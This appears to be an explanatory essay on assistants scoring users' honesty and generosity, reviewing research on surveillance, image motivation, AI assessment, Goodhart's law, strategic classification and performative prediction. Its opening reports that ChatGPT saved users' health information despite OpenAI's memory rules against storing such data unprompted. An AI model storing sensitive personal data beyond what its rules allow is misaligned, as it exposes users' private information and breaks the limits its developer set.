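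Dash and colleagues report that, under OpenAI's separate rules for memory, ChatGPT should not save sensitive information, such as a user's race, religion or health, unless the user asks it to. Yet ChatGPT's notes on about a third of the participants in their study contained health information. They do not list moral character among their examples of sensitive information, though many people would mind a stranger reading "User is dishonest" more than reading about their cough.

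### Messages the assistant helped to write

Assistants also write or polish many of the messages that someone might use to judge a user's character. For *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues had three language models rewrite texts by people who had filled in psychological questionnaires. The researchers trained programs to predict the writers' traits from the original texts, then ran the same programs on the rewritten ones. The table gives the results as F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and are lowered by both missed cases and false alarms.

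| Trait | Original texts | Rewritten texts | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral values | 0.640 | 0.578 | 0.521 |
| Empathy | 0.657 | 0.603 | 0.541 |
| Personality | 0.658 | 0.602 | 0.514 |

The programs were not far above chance to begin with, so the small drops after rewriting removed about half of their advantage over guessing for moral values and empathy, and about two fifths for personality. Rewriting hardly changed the meaning of the texts, so the programs must have relied partly on style.

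The errors were also systematic. After rewriting, the programs more often judged that writers had strong moral concerns and less often that they had high empathy. A score based on such programs would make people who polish their messages with AI look more principled and less warm than people who don't. The rewriting models are now several generations old, and a developer could recover some accuracy by training on rewritten texts. But the writers in this study had drafted their texts in full. A message that an assistant composes from a one-line instruction contains much less evidence about the person who sent it.

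Unlike an outsider who sees only the message, Ruth's assistant also has access to her instruction. The note her friend received in June may have been warm and apologetic because a model wrote it. If Ruth had typed "tell her I'm ill, I'm going out with someone else", that would be far better evidence about her truthfulness than anything in the note. A developer could score only what users type themselves.

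It can be hard to tell whether a record of a conversation shows the user's conduct or the assistant's. Suppose a user, Ruth, asks for a polite way to cancel, the assistant offers three excuses, and she picks the shortest. If she learns that her instructions count towards her honesty score, she may start writing her excuses without the assistant, and the record would then omit them.

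## What being watched does to good behaviour and to what it proves

Once Ruth knows that her assistant keeps a record of her conduct, she has a reason to act honestly even if she doesn't value honesty. Plato described this difficulty in Book II of the *Republic*, where the character Glaucon tells the story of a shepherd, usually known as Gyges, who finds a ring that makes him invisible. The shepherd uses it to seduce the queen, kill the king and take the throne. Glaucon claims that a just man with such a ring would soon behave as badly as an unjust one.

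Socrates spends much of the dialogue arguing that people are better off being just, with or without the ring. Whether or not he is right, the story raises a separate problem about evidence. A principled person and a person who merely fears detection act alike while others can see and punish them, so an observer can't tell them apart. Glaucon adds that a good reputation causes the same problem, since a man might act justly for the honours and gifts it brings. To learn whether he is just for the sake of justice, we would have to strip him of that reputation.

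### How much one honest act proves

We can put numbers on Glaucon's point with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. Suppose 30 per cent of people are principled and always act honestly, and everyone else acts honestly 95 per cent of the time when watched and 50 per cent when not.

Suppose 1,000 people each find an overpayment that nobody else will ever notice. All 300 principled people return it, and so do 350 of the other 700. If Ruth is one of these 650, the chance that she is principled is 300 / 650, or 46 per cent. If all 1,000 know that the client will check, 965 return the money and the chance falls to 300 / 965, or 31 per cent, which is barely higher than the 30 per cent we started with.

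For a run of acts it is easier to work with odds:

odds after = odds before × (chance that a principled person acts this way / chance that anyone else does)

The odds that Ruth is principled start at 3:7. Each honest act multiplies them by 2 (1 / 0.5) if it was unwatched and by about 1.05 (1 / 0.95) if it was watched.

| Honest acts in a row | Chance she is principled, if unwatched | Chance she is principled, if watched |
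|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 31% |
| 5 | 93% | 36% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 42% |

Ten watched acts are therefore weaker evidence than one unwatched act, and it takes 14 to match it.

An assistant has far more than 14 acts on record, but how much the extra acts prove depends on how unprincipled people's lapses are distributed. If an unprincipled person has a separate 5 per cent chance of slipping in each watched act, then on the same arithmetic 100 watched acts without a lapse would raise the chance that someone is principled to 99 per cent. If instead 95 per cent of unprincipled people always behave when watched and the other 5 per cent never do, a spotless watched record leaves that chance at 31 per cent, however long it is. Real people are probably somewhere in between, and a developer could get some idea of where by checking whether the lapses on record come from many users or from the same few.

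Watched acts are better evidence of principle when honesty is expensive. If the overpayment were $30,000 and Ruth were close to bankruptcy, perhaps only 60 per cent of unprincipled people would return it even with the client checking. A single refund would then raise the chance that she is principled to 42 per cent, as much as ten refunds that cost her little.

### Reward and reputation as rival motives

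The Bayes example divides people into two types, which suits a refund better than a donation, since people can give more or less and for several reasons at once. The economists Bénabou and Tirole (2006), in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, model a person who chooses how much to give. Call the amount a. She picks the a that makes this sum as large as possible:

(v + mp)a − C(a) + x[gE(v) − hE(m)]

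Her intrinsic value, v, is how much she cares about the good that each dollar does. The material reward is p, such as a tax credit for each dollar given, and m is how much money matters to her. C(a) is the cost of giving, which rises faster the more she gives. The whole last term is image motivation, her concern for her reputation. In it, E(v) and E(m) are her audience's best guesses at how caring and how greedy she is, based on what she gives and what she gets for it. The weights g and h are how much she wants to look caring and how much she wants not to look greedy. The visibility of the gift is x, and the term is zero when x is zero.

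She keeps giving until one more dollar costs her as much as it brings in:

C′(a) = v + mp + r

C′(a) is the cost of the last dollar she gives, and r is the reputation it earns her. An audience that sees the gift and knows roughly what it cost her can work out the left-hand side. From this they learn only the total on the right-hand side, but they want to know v.

How well they can guess v depends on how much the other two terms vary between people. If the three terms are independent and follow bell curves, the share of the variation that comes from real concern for others is

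share = var(v) / (var(v) + p²var(m) + var(r))

where var is the variance. With no reward and no audience, the share is 1, so bigger gifts (at equal cost) always mean more concern. Add a reward that appeals to some people more than others, so that p²var(m) is as large as var(v), and the share falls to a half. Make the gift visible as well, with var(r) equally large, and it falls to a third. The correlation between giving and concern is the square root of the share, so it drops from 1 to 0.71 and then to 0.58.

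Visible giving is a weaker signal because people differ in how much they care about their image, and an audience can't easily tell who cares a lot. If everyone cared equally, the audience could subtract the same r from everybody and rank people correctly by what was left.

Bénabou and Tirole call the resulting doubt about motives an "overjustification effect", and show that it can make rewards backfire. A tax credit makes a gift look less generous, so r shrinks. If r shrinks by more than mp grows, people give less than before the credit. This differs from a lasting change of motive, because nobody in the model has become less caring. The same logic applies to an assistant that shows a user's generosity scores to their friends, which raises x, and to an insurer that offers discounts for high scores, which raises p.

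Ruth couldn't avoid all this by keeping her score to herself, because she would still see it. Bénabou and Tirole also apply the theory to self-respect, where the audience is the person herself. Someone who isn't sure how generous she is may give partly to reassure herself, and a monthly score would make that reassurance more vivid.

The model also suggests that an assistant could learn more from anonymous donations than people can. According to Bénabou and Tirole, only a few per cent of donations are anonymous, and human acquaintances learn nothing from those because they don't know who gave. An assistant with access to Ruth's bank account does know, so it could see the gifts that reveal most about her, provided that she doesn't think of the assistant as part of her audience when she gives.

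### How people judge public virtue

People do seem to reason roughly as the theory suggests. Kraft-Todd, Kleiman-Weiner and Young (2023), in *Virtue Discounting*, ran 14 online experiments with 9,360 participants. Each participant read about a woman who had done generous things, such as giving blood, or impartial things, such as hearing both sides of a dispute. Some read that she did them in private, others that she did them in public. They then rated how generous or impartial she was from 0 to 100.

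| | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Generosity | 84.2 | 71.3 |
| Impartiality | 80.1 | 73.0 |

The gap is about 13 points for generosity and 7 for impartiality. These averages somewhat overstate the effect of publicity alone, because several of the experiments also described the public woman as motivated by her reputation. When the description gave no motive, she scored only 5.6 points lower across both virtues. Participants still rated her well above the middle of the scale, so they doubted her virtue but did not reject it.

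In two of the experiments, some participants weren't told whether the woman's generous acts were public. They rated her about as highly as participants who were told she acted in private. So people apparently give less credit for public generosity, rather than extra credit for private generosity. They also seem to assume good motives until they have a reason to doubt them.

When the experimenters said whether the woman acted from principle or for her reputation, being watched no longer clearly affected how people judged her. Publicity matters to observers mainly as a clue to motive, and an assistant sometimes has better clues than the size of the audience. If Ruth asks for help with a message about a refund and types "make sure he knows I spotted it myself", the assistant has some direct evidence of image motivation.

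Kraft-Todd and colleagues offer several reasons why people discount generosity more than fairness. Laws and social expectations require fairness, so a person who treats everyone equally may only be following the rules, which looks less self-serving than seeking admiration. Fairness also has a fixed standard, zero bias, whereas a generous person can always give more, and a large gift may be a way to advertise wealth. In earlier studies they cite, adults and children would rather throw away a spare item than give it to one of two people and look biased. The experiments don't show which of these reasons matters most.

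Bénabou and Tirole's distinction between honour and stigma suggests the same. A good act brings honour when few people do it, but when nearly everyone does it, doing it brings little credit and failing to do it brings stigma. Ruth's food bank payments mainly earn honour, while failing to return a client's money would mainly bring stigma. If the findings on impartiality carry over to honest dealing, which these experiments did not test, people would discount a visible refund less than a visible donation.

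Participants spent about five minutes rating imaginary women. Their ratings show what observers believe, not whether those beliefs are correct. Someone who gives in public may be no less generous than someone who gives in private. Public giving can also do more good, because other people may copy it. Some participants suspected that the woman who gave in public was trying to lead by example, and this suspicion was associated with slightly higher ratings of her virtue.

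People who distrust public virtue in others may still display their own because they expect observers to judge them more favourably. *People are More Skeptical of Others' Public Virtue Motivations than Their Own* (Law, Wylie and colleagues, 2025) tested this explanation in four studies with 2,511 people. Some participants imagined doing something good in public and predicted how observers would judge them, while others judged another person who did the same. In two studies, the first group expected their motives to be seen as more principled and less concerned with reputation than the second group judged the other person's motives to be. The first group also expected to seem more trustworthy than the other person did. Only one of three studies found a difference in overall moral goodness.

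The gap disappeared in the last study, where the same people made both judgments side by side. But people rarely make that comparison outside an experiment. A user who can display a generosity score may therefore overestimate how much it will impress her friends, and put more effort into raising it than their admiration justifies.

### What an audience does to conduct

The Bayes example assumed that being watched raises unprincipled people's honesty from 50 to 95 per cent. The average effect in experiments is much smaller. *Does Observability Affect Prosociality?* (Bradley, Lawrence and Ferguson, 2018) pooled 134 results from studies with 788,164 participants and found a correlation of 0.14 between being observed and acting to benefit others. With a correlation of that size, a randomly chosen observed person is more generous than a randomly chosen unobserved one about 58 times in 100. The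 effect was larger when real people were watching, when the choices had real consequences and when the study took place in a laboratory.

With an effect of that size, a correlation of 0.14, being watched would raise the share of people in the example who return the money from 65 per cent to about 78, instead of 96.5. One watched refund would raise the chance that Ruth is principled from 30 to 38 per cent. That is less than the 46 per cent for an unwatched refund but well above the 31 per cent for a watched one under the original figures. This suggests that ordinary watching weakens the evidence but doesn't eliminate it. The original figures are more realistic for cases like a client who is certain to check the invoice, because being caught would have consequences that a passive onlooker doesn't impose.

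For a while it seemed that people didn't need a real observer to behave better. In 2006 Bateson, Nettle and Roberts alternated pictures of eyes and flowers each week above an honesty box in a university coffee room. People paid nearly three times as much for their drinks in the weeks with eyes. The idea that an inexpensive poster could make people more generous was charming, and it spread quickly.

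The effect of watching eyes has not held up for generosity. *Artificial Surveillance Cues Do Not Increase Generosity* (Northover and colleagues, 2017) reports two pooled analyses, of 26 and 27 experiments, in which images of eyes neither increased how much people gave nor made them more likely to give anything. The evidence on bad behaviour is more favourable. In 2019 Dear and colleagues pooled 15 experiments on acts such as littering and found them about a third less common when such images were present. That is a much smaller body of work, and the early coffee-room result is a reason to be careful with it. The results on generosity suggest that a picture of a camera in the corner of an assistant's screen would affect users less than the belief that somebody will see and use the record.

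Being watched can also make people behave worse. Thiel and colleagues (2021), in *Stripped of Agency*, surveyed more than 100 American employees and found that those whose employers monitored them were more likely to take unapproved breaks, damage property, steal equipment and work slowly on purpose. The survey couldn't show that monitoring caused this, because employers may monitor staff who already misbehave. The researchers therefore gave 200 employees tasks that offered a chance to cheat and told half of them that they were under surveillance, and the monitored half cheated more.

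Thiel and colleagues think monitored people feel less responsible for their own conduct because that responsibility seems to have passed to whoever is watching. The effect was weaker among employees who felt their employer treated them fairly. If an assistant has a similar effect, Ruth might stop asking herself whether she has charged a client correctly, because she assumes the software would have flagged a mistake.

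Monitoring has also worked as employers intended. *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2015) studied 392 American restaurants that installed software to detect theft by staff. Theft fell and productivity rose, mostly because existing employees changed their behaviour rather than because restaurants replaced them. The software looked for specific kinds of theft, which may be why it succeeded where vaguer surveillance provoked cheating. But a manager who reads the records after installation can no longer distinguish waiters who used to steal from those who never did.

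Even an observer with no power to reward or punish can change what people do, and not always for the better. In the experiment reported in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants made a first choice, saw an AI's recommendation and then gave a final answer. Their pay depended only on whether that answer was correct. Some learned that a member of the research team would review how they used the AI. These participants followed its advice less often than the others and gave fewer correct answers, so they earned less. Apparently, they didn't want to look dependent on a machine.

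### When the observer is an AI

All this research concerns human observers, or machines with humans behind them. People may care less about being judged by a machine. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) cites an experiment by Cohn, Gesche and Maréchal in which people cheated more on a coin-tossing task when they reported the result to a machine than to a person. It also cites evidence that people feel less guilty about making unfair offers to an AI. If people do care less, then those who believe only a machine will see their records may behave more as they would unwatched than those who expect a person to read them.

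When a machine's judgment has consequences, people adapt their behaviour to what they think will earn a good assessment. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 participants. People presented themselves as more analytical and less intuitive when they expected an AI to assess them than when they expected a human. They apparently believed that an AI would give more weight to analysis than to feeling.

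In one study, 513 people imagined applying to a college and described how they would approach a task. Their answers were more analytical with an AI assessor than with a human one (an average of 6.00 against 5.59 on a seven-point scale) and less intuitive (4.20 against 4.82). The pattern also appeared when something was at stake. The researchers asked 1,789 people to rank eight of their own attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, to qualify for a research pool. Those who expected an algorithm to judge the ranking put the analytical attributes higher. A small field test with 278 freelancers, who thought they were applying for work on an event, gave a similar result, though the researchers couldn't fully randomise who saw which advertisement.

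Another study included a comparison group who described themselves without being assessed. They rated their analytical thinking at 5.42 on average, compared with 5.60 for people who expected a human assessor and 5.85 for people who expected an AI. Expecting either kind of assessor raised the average rating, and expecting an AI raised it more than twice as much.

Goergen and colleagues then asked whether this would change who gets the job. If an employer accepted everyone who scored at least 6, 27 per cent of participants would be accepted under AI assessment but not under human assessment. The AI probably did not cause all of these cases, because people don't answer a questionnaire identically twice, and some would have reached 6 on a second attempt anyway. Other cut-off scores gave similar patterns.

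In the same study, people also said they gave less weight to ethical and social considerations when they expected an AI to assess them instead of a human. The researchers treated this result as exploratory. If it holds up, an AI assessor would record less moral concern than a human interviewer simply because people assumed such concern wouldn't count. People would presumably overstate their moral concern to an assistant that openly scores virtue.

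Correcting people's beliefs about AI changed how they presented themselves but didn't make them ignore the assessor. When participants had to write down why they might be wrong about what the algorithm was good at, they presented themselves much as they would to a human. When they had to explain why an algorithm might be able to focus on emotions and intuition, they presented themselves as less analytical than people with a human assessor did. Telling users exactly what an honesty score rewards would probably redirect their efforts in the same way, which is close to deliberate gaming. Having a human make the final decision reduced the effect of AI assessment but did not remove it.

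The experiments support a narrower conclusion than de Bellis's claim that "We become what we believe AI wants to see", quoted in the University of St.Gallen's news release on the research, *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour* (2025). They measured how people described themselves on one or two occasions, and someone who calls herself analytical on a form hasn't necessarily become so.

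An experiment by Treiman and colleagues provides some evidence of a change that outlasts the observation. It used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and neither player gets anything if the other rejects the split. In the experiment, 213 people responded to 24 proposals for splitting $10, half from an AI and half from another person. Some learned that their choices would train an AI that they would meet in a later session, and a picture of a webcam reminded them of this in every round. They rejected offers of $3 or less more often than the other participants did, but treated fairer offers the same.

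Those participants might have been trying to get better offers for themselves later. But people also rejected more unfair offers when only strangers would meet the AI they had trained. According to TRIADS, the Washington University institute that funded the work, the result was much the same when nobody would meet it.

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, extended this to five experiments, then invited participants back to play again and told them that their choices would not train an AI. Those who had trained one before still rejected more unfair offers, and the researchers conclude that the new behaviour had become a habit. One further session of the same game is far from enough to show that months with an assistant would change someone's character, but the result suggests that people may not return to their original behaviour straight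 away when told they are no longer being observed.

Rejecting an unfair offer is also an odd measure of virtue. People who do it insist on fair treatment for themselves, at a cost to both players, but they may not treat others fairly. Participants in the 2023 experiment also had very little to lose. They received 5 per cent of the amount from one randomly chosen round, so turning down $3 cost them less than a cent on average.

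It is also unclear whether the participants were trying to make AI fairer. In Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Kool says the experiment may simply have brought out people's natural tendency to reject unfair offers. *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) gives this some support. In its three experiments, people rejected unfair offers even when accepting them would have earned more both immediately and later, which suggests they acted more on intuition than calculation. Someone whose behaviour shifts in this way isn't consciously performing, so asking her whether she has changed it for the AI's benefit might not reveal the shift.

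Most people who use AI products never pay this much attention to what happens to their data. In *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026), participants could agree to let their choices train an AI and could read about how this would work. Most agreed, and most didn't read the information. Those who agreed without reading played like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read it rejected more unfair offers. More detailed information had no greater effect than a short notice. The readers chose to read, so they may already have differed from the rest, but the result implies that a typical consent box doesn't change most people's behaviour.

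A prediction can also affect conduct if people believe it. The experiments in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) used a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory. A participant sees two boxes and can take both or only the second. The first holds a guaranteed reward, and the second holds a larger one only if a predictor expected her to leave the first behind. People were more likely to leave the guaranteed reward when they thought the predictor was an AI. Over five rounds in which the AI always predicted that they would take both boxes, more and more people did, so its apparent accuracy rose.

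The participants may only have been learning from experience, since anyone who gave up the guaranteed reward in those rounds got nothing. Still, the AI's record improved even though it had no better information about them. A developer who checks an honesty score against users' later conduct should therefore keep the score from the users until the check is over, because some of them may otherwise change their behaviour to match it.

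### What a constant observer cannot see

When being watched makes people behave better, their behaviour becomes weaker evidence of their character. If watching made everyone in the Bayes example act honestly, all 1,000 people would return the money and every client would be better off, but each refund would leave the chance that the person is principled at 30 per cent. A developer has to decide whether the product is for improving conduct or measuring character.

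Being unwatched means something slightly different for honesty than for generosity. Ruth's honesty is tested when nobody would find out if she did the wrong thing. Her client knows about the March refund because she told him, but he hadn't noticed the overpayment, so she could have kept the money without being caught. Her generosity is tested when nobody would find out that she had done the right thing, so her Saturdays with Mrs Alder are good evidence if she never mentions them. An assistant that sees her bank account, messages and calendar removes both conditions, because it would notice if she kept the money and would also notice her visits.

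It removes them only if she has it in mind. Suppose unprincipled people thought there was an even chance that someone was watching, and were honest 72.5 per cent of the time, halfway between the two earlier figures. One honest act would then raise the chance that a person is principled to 37 per cent, whether or not anyone was watching. A company known for occasional hidden checks would therefore weaken everything its users did between checks as evidence of their character.

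A developer could watch in secret, as Hartshorne and May did with their hidden marks on pencils, or even plant an overpayment to see what Ruth does. Such tests give good evidence only while people don't suspect them, and their ethics are a separate matter. A consent notice that nobody reads has a similar effect and takes less planning. Ruth would have agreed to the observation without knowing about it, so her conduct would be undisturbed and the data useful, but her consent would be doubtful.

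An assistant might do better to rely on acts recorded before its user thought about being judged. When Ruth asked her assistant how honest she was, she reminded herself that it could tell her. She had made the March refund before she asked. If another client overpays her next March and she returns the money just as promptly, the bank will record an identical transfer, but the assistant should give it less weight.

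## How people adapt to a score

People who know only that an AI is assessing them have to guess what will impress it, as did those who made themselves sound more analytical, but people who know how a score works can do exactly what raises it. Suppose Ruth's assistant labels every user with ten recorded kind acts in a year "generous". A user who has done seven knows she needs three more and can pick the easiest ones.

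### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

The British economist Charles Goodhart described this problem in a 1975 article on monetary policy. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes him as writing that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. The better-known version, about measures that become targets, came from later writers on accountability. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) explains that a regularity can be genuine and still depend on the institutions in place when people collected the data. For example, donations may well correlate with generosity while nobody counts them, but stop correlating once a person's label depends on them.

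The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion at about the same time. According to Campbell's law, the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt the number, and the more the number distorts the activity it was supposed to monitor. In an experiment in Texarkana, for example, private contractors gave extra lessons to children who were behind at school, and the contractors' pay depended on how much the children's test scores rose. The contractors taught the answers to questions on the test, so the scores no longer measured what the children knew, and the children had spent their lessons on those answers.

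Campbell trusted the census more than the vote count in Chicago, although the vote had far more safeguards, because hardly any political decisions had depended on the census. He also advised evaluators to judge policies and programmes but never individual people, who may sabotage an evaluation if their careers are at stake. People would have the same reason to sabotage a character score if a job or a loan depended on it.

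### A label that takes ten kind acts

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models Goodhart's law as a game. It starts from the finding that students whose parents own more books do better at school. If a school chose students by the number of books their parents own, parents could buy books that nobody reads.

In the game, a designer publishes a rule f, which gives each person a result based on her recorded features x. The person can change her features to x′ at a cost c(x, x′), and she picks the x′ that makes this difference as large as possible:

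f(x′) − c(x, x′)

A person adapts to a score if the better result is worth the effort to her. The designer knows this and wants a rule that still sorts people correctly by their original features.

Suppose that the "generous" label is worth 4 units to each user and that each extra kind act costs 1. A user with seven acts can get the label for 3 units, so she does three more. A user with five would have to spend 5, so she doesn't bother. For a user with exactly six, the cost equals the benefit. If she makes the effort, as Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) assume in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, everyone with six or more acts now qualifies for a label that the designer meant for people with ten. (Hardt and colleagues assume that she stays put, which would make it seven or more.)

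The designer can respond by raising the threshold to fourteen acts. Users who started with nine would now need five more, so they give up, and the label again goes only to people who started with ten or more. But those who started with ten must do four more acts to keep it. The burden of those acts is 4 units, equal to the label's value, so they are no better off than if the label didn't exist.

The table shows what happens with 1,000 users if 50 start with one act, 50 with two, and so on up to twenty.

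| Bar | Users with the label | Of these, started below ten | Extra acts by users who started below ten | Extra acts by users who started with ten or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 750 | 200 | 500 | 0 |
| 12 | 650 | 100 | 350 | 150 |
| 14 | 550 | 0 | 0 | 500 |

Milli and colleagues define the "social burden" of a rule as the average cost that deserving people must bear to qualify. In this example, it rises from zero to 0.91 units. They prove for a broad class of cost functions that when people adapt, a designer must increase the social burden to improve on the rule that would be best if nobody adapted. They argue that designers should usually choose an intermediate rule, which here might be a bar of twelve.

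They also prove that the burden can fall more heavily on disadvantaged groups, and that the gap widens as the designer's accuracy improves. Suppose each extra act takes 2 units of effort for a user who works two jobs. If she starts with ten acts and needs four more, they would take 8 units, so she loses the label, while a user with more free time and the same ten acts keeps it.

In this example the designer has only one number to choose. When a rule uses many features and the difficulty of changing them follows no simple pattern, Hardt and colleagues show that even getting close to the best rule can be computationally intractable. According to *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026), there is probably no fast general method even for finding a rule that beats its close alternatives. The problem is manageable when the difficulty follows a simpler pattern. Hardt and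 colleagues' method was more accurate than a standard one on data about spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, even when spammers gamed the rule only a little.

### Gaming and improvement

In Hardt and colleagues' model, the designer cares only about the features people started with, so every change is a nuisance. But the 500 extra acts in the table may be real visits and gifts, which help the people who receive them even if the giver's character stays the same. They might also make the giver more generous. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) calls a response to a rule "improvement" if it raises the quality that the rule is meant to predict, and "gaming" if it changes only the prediction.

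Their example is a software company that favours job applicants who have contributed to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better engineers, applicants who contribute more to get the job will improve. If skilled engineers just tend to contribute more, the extra contributions won't change the applicants' skill. Contributions and skill would be correlated in the company's past data in both cases, so the company can't tell from that correlation whether rewarding contributions will make applicants more skilled.

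Kind acts raise the same problem. Suppose a user does three more of them to be labeled generous. If generosity produces kind acts but kind acts don't build generosity, she is gaming the score. But if Aristotle was right that people acquire virtues by practice, she may be becoming more generous.

Miller and colleagues prove that any method that reliably finds a rule that encourages improvement, or reports that none exists, can also be used to discover causes, which generally can't be done from past data alone. Suppose kind acts and generosity are directly linked, and people can change only the acts. If the method finds a rule that raises generosity, the acts must cause generosity. If it reports that no such rule exists, generosity must cause the acts.

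To test whether the label makes people more generous, a developer could offer it to randomly chosen users and later compare their generosity with other users' in private choices that don't count towards it. The label may not work, since plausible incentives often fail. Miller and colleagues mention evidence that rewarding employees for punctuality doesn't make them more productive. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020) suggests learning from people's attempts to raise their scores. If users do more of the recorded acts but become no more generous, the acts evidently don't build generosity. The developer would need a separate measure of generosity to find this out.

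Even a designer who understands the causes sees only the recorded results of people's effort. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, work out when a rule can still steer that effort. In their example, a teacher grades students on a test and homework. Studying raises both marks, cheating raises only the test mark, and looking up answers online raises only the homework mark.

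Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to each mark, while an hour of either shortcut adds 3 points to one mark. If only the test counts, cheating raises the grade more than studying does. If the grade is the average of the two marks, an hour of studying adds 2 points and an hour of either shortcut adds 1.5, so studying raises it more. But if each shortcut added 5 points an hour, a student could split the hour between them and gain 2.5 points on each mark, so no weighting of the marks would make studying the better choice.

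Kleinberg and Raghavan prove more generally that a rule can encourage the effort the designer wants unless people can do better on the recorded features by switching to other actions. If any reasonable rule works, a weighted sum of the features also works. Ruth's assistant might therefore count both the visits in her calendar and the thanks she receives. She could invent visits or fish for thanks, but a real visit to Mrs Alder might add to both counts. Counting both could therefore make visiting the easiest way to get a high score, though the score would not show whether Ruth wanted to go.

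People can hurt themselves by trying to improve a score. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite Virginia Eubanks's concern about a child welfare risk tool that factors in a family's use of food stamps or public housing. Families may avoid help they need for fear of looking risky. If an honesty score counted against users what they confess to their assistant, a user who had lied to a friend might avoid asking how to put it right.

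### Models that change what they predict

Developers usually respond to changes in people's behaviour by retraining the model on newer data, but the old model helped to produce that data. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences what it predicts. For example, a low score can make a loan more expensive and so harder to repay.

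Suppose that a model predicts how many kind acts each user will do in a year. One user, Ben, would do 6 without any score. Charities approach people with high scores, so he does one more for every two acts that the model predicts:

acts = 6 + 0.5 × prediction

If the model starts by predicting 6, Ben does 9. After retraining, it predicts 9 and he does 10.5, on average. The next predictions are 10.5 and 11.25, and later ones settle at 12, because 6 + 0.5 × 12 = 12. Perdomo and colleagues call a model stable when retraining it on the data it helped create produces the same model.

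Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles if people's behaviour changes only a little when the model changes, and if the measure of error that training minimises is mathematically well behaved. Otherwise it may never settle. If Ben did 1.5 extra acts for each one predicted, the predictions would go from 6 to 15 to 28.5 and keep rising until he ran out of time. Predictions can also swing back and forth, as in one of the paper's examples, where a high prediction always leads to a low outcome and a low prediction to a high one, so each retrained model is as wrong as the last. A user who relaxed whenever her score was high and made an effort whenever it was low could have this effect.

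A stable model can still measure the wrong thing. Suppose another user, Cara, would do 8 kind acts without a score, and each act the model predicts adds 0.2 acts to her total, compared with 0.5 for Ben. The model's predictions for her settle at 10. It predicts 12 acts for Ben and 10 for Cara, and both predictions are correct, so a developer who checks them against the record will find no error. But the model ranks Ben above Cara, even though she would do more kind acts than he would if nobody were scoring them.

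*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) gives some grounds for optimism. Hardt assumes that part of the outcome, like the 6 and 8 acts here, doesn't depend on the model, and calls this part the stable signal. If everyone responds to predictions equally strongly, retraining with a suitable penalty on large predictions will rank people by the stable signal, even when the model's influence is much larger than the signal. When people respond unequally, as Ben and Cara do, the ranking can be wrong.

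Even then, a developer may be able to recover the signal from successive models. Ben's predictions went from 6 to 9 to 10.5. The second increase was half the first, so the strength of his response is 0.5. Subtracting half the first prediction from the second, 9 − 3, gives the 6 acts he would do without a score. This works only if his response stays the same from one round to the next. Real records are also noisy, so a developer would probably need averages over many similar users. And a stable signal isn't necessarily generosity. If Cara does more because she has more money, retraining will preserve that difference as well as it would preserve a difference in generosity.

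### Secrecy, audits and signals that are hard to fake

A developer could keep the rule secret so that users don't know what to change. Hardt and colleagues don't consider this a robust solution, because rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from the results. They accept, though, that some rules may need secrecy to be accurate. Kleinberg and Raghavan add that secrecy favours insiders who know how the system works. An assistant's rule would be especially easy to discover, since a user could describe invented people to it and see which ones it called generous. Secrecy also doesn't stop people from adapting. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) models people who only partly understand a rule, and such people may put their effort into the wrong things.

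Random audits could deter people from inventing kind acts. Suppose a user who has done none can invent ten at a total cost of 1 unit. The label is worth 4, so she gains 3. Now suppose that auditors check a share q of all labels, and that anyone they catch loses the label and another 8 units. Her expected gain becomes

4(1 − q) − 8q − 1 = 3 − 12q

which reaches zero when q is a quarter. With a harsher penalty, auditors could check fewer labels, but it would also do more harm to an honest user whose neighbour has forgotten her visits. Audits wouldn't catch anyone who really made the visits, even if she made them only for the label. And to check Ruth's visits, somebody would have to ask Mrs Alder, who would then learn that they earn points.

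The remaining defence is to count only things that are hard to fake. Suppose being labelled generous is worth 4 units to a person. A signal then separates generous people from others if the burden of producing it is less than 4 units for generous people and more than 4 for everyone else. Spending Saturdays with an elderly neighbour for several years might meet this condition, especially if most of the visits came before the label existed. But someone who has just moved to a new town has no such record. Large donations are a worse signal because they are easier for the rich.

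### Applicants and assessors that both use AI

AI can make a signal less informative by removing the effort needed to produce it. A cover letter tailored to the job once showed some effort and ability, because it took time to write. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied the online labour platform Freelancer.com after it gave some workers an AI tool for writing these letters. Workers with the tool sent letters that matched the job posts more closely, but the correlation between a close match and a callback fell by 52 per cent. Employers relied more on work histories, which are harder to fake.

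This change can hurt the people whom the old signal helped. Galdin and Silbert (2025) also used data from Freelancer.com in *Making Talk Cheap*. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, report that Galdin and Silbert found employers hire high-ability workers 19 per cent less often when AI makes written applications uninformative.

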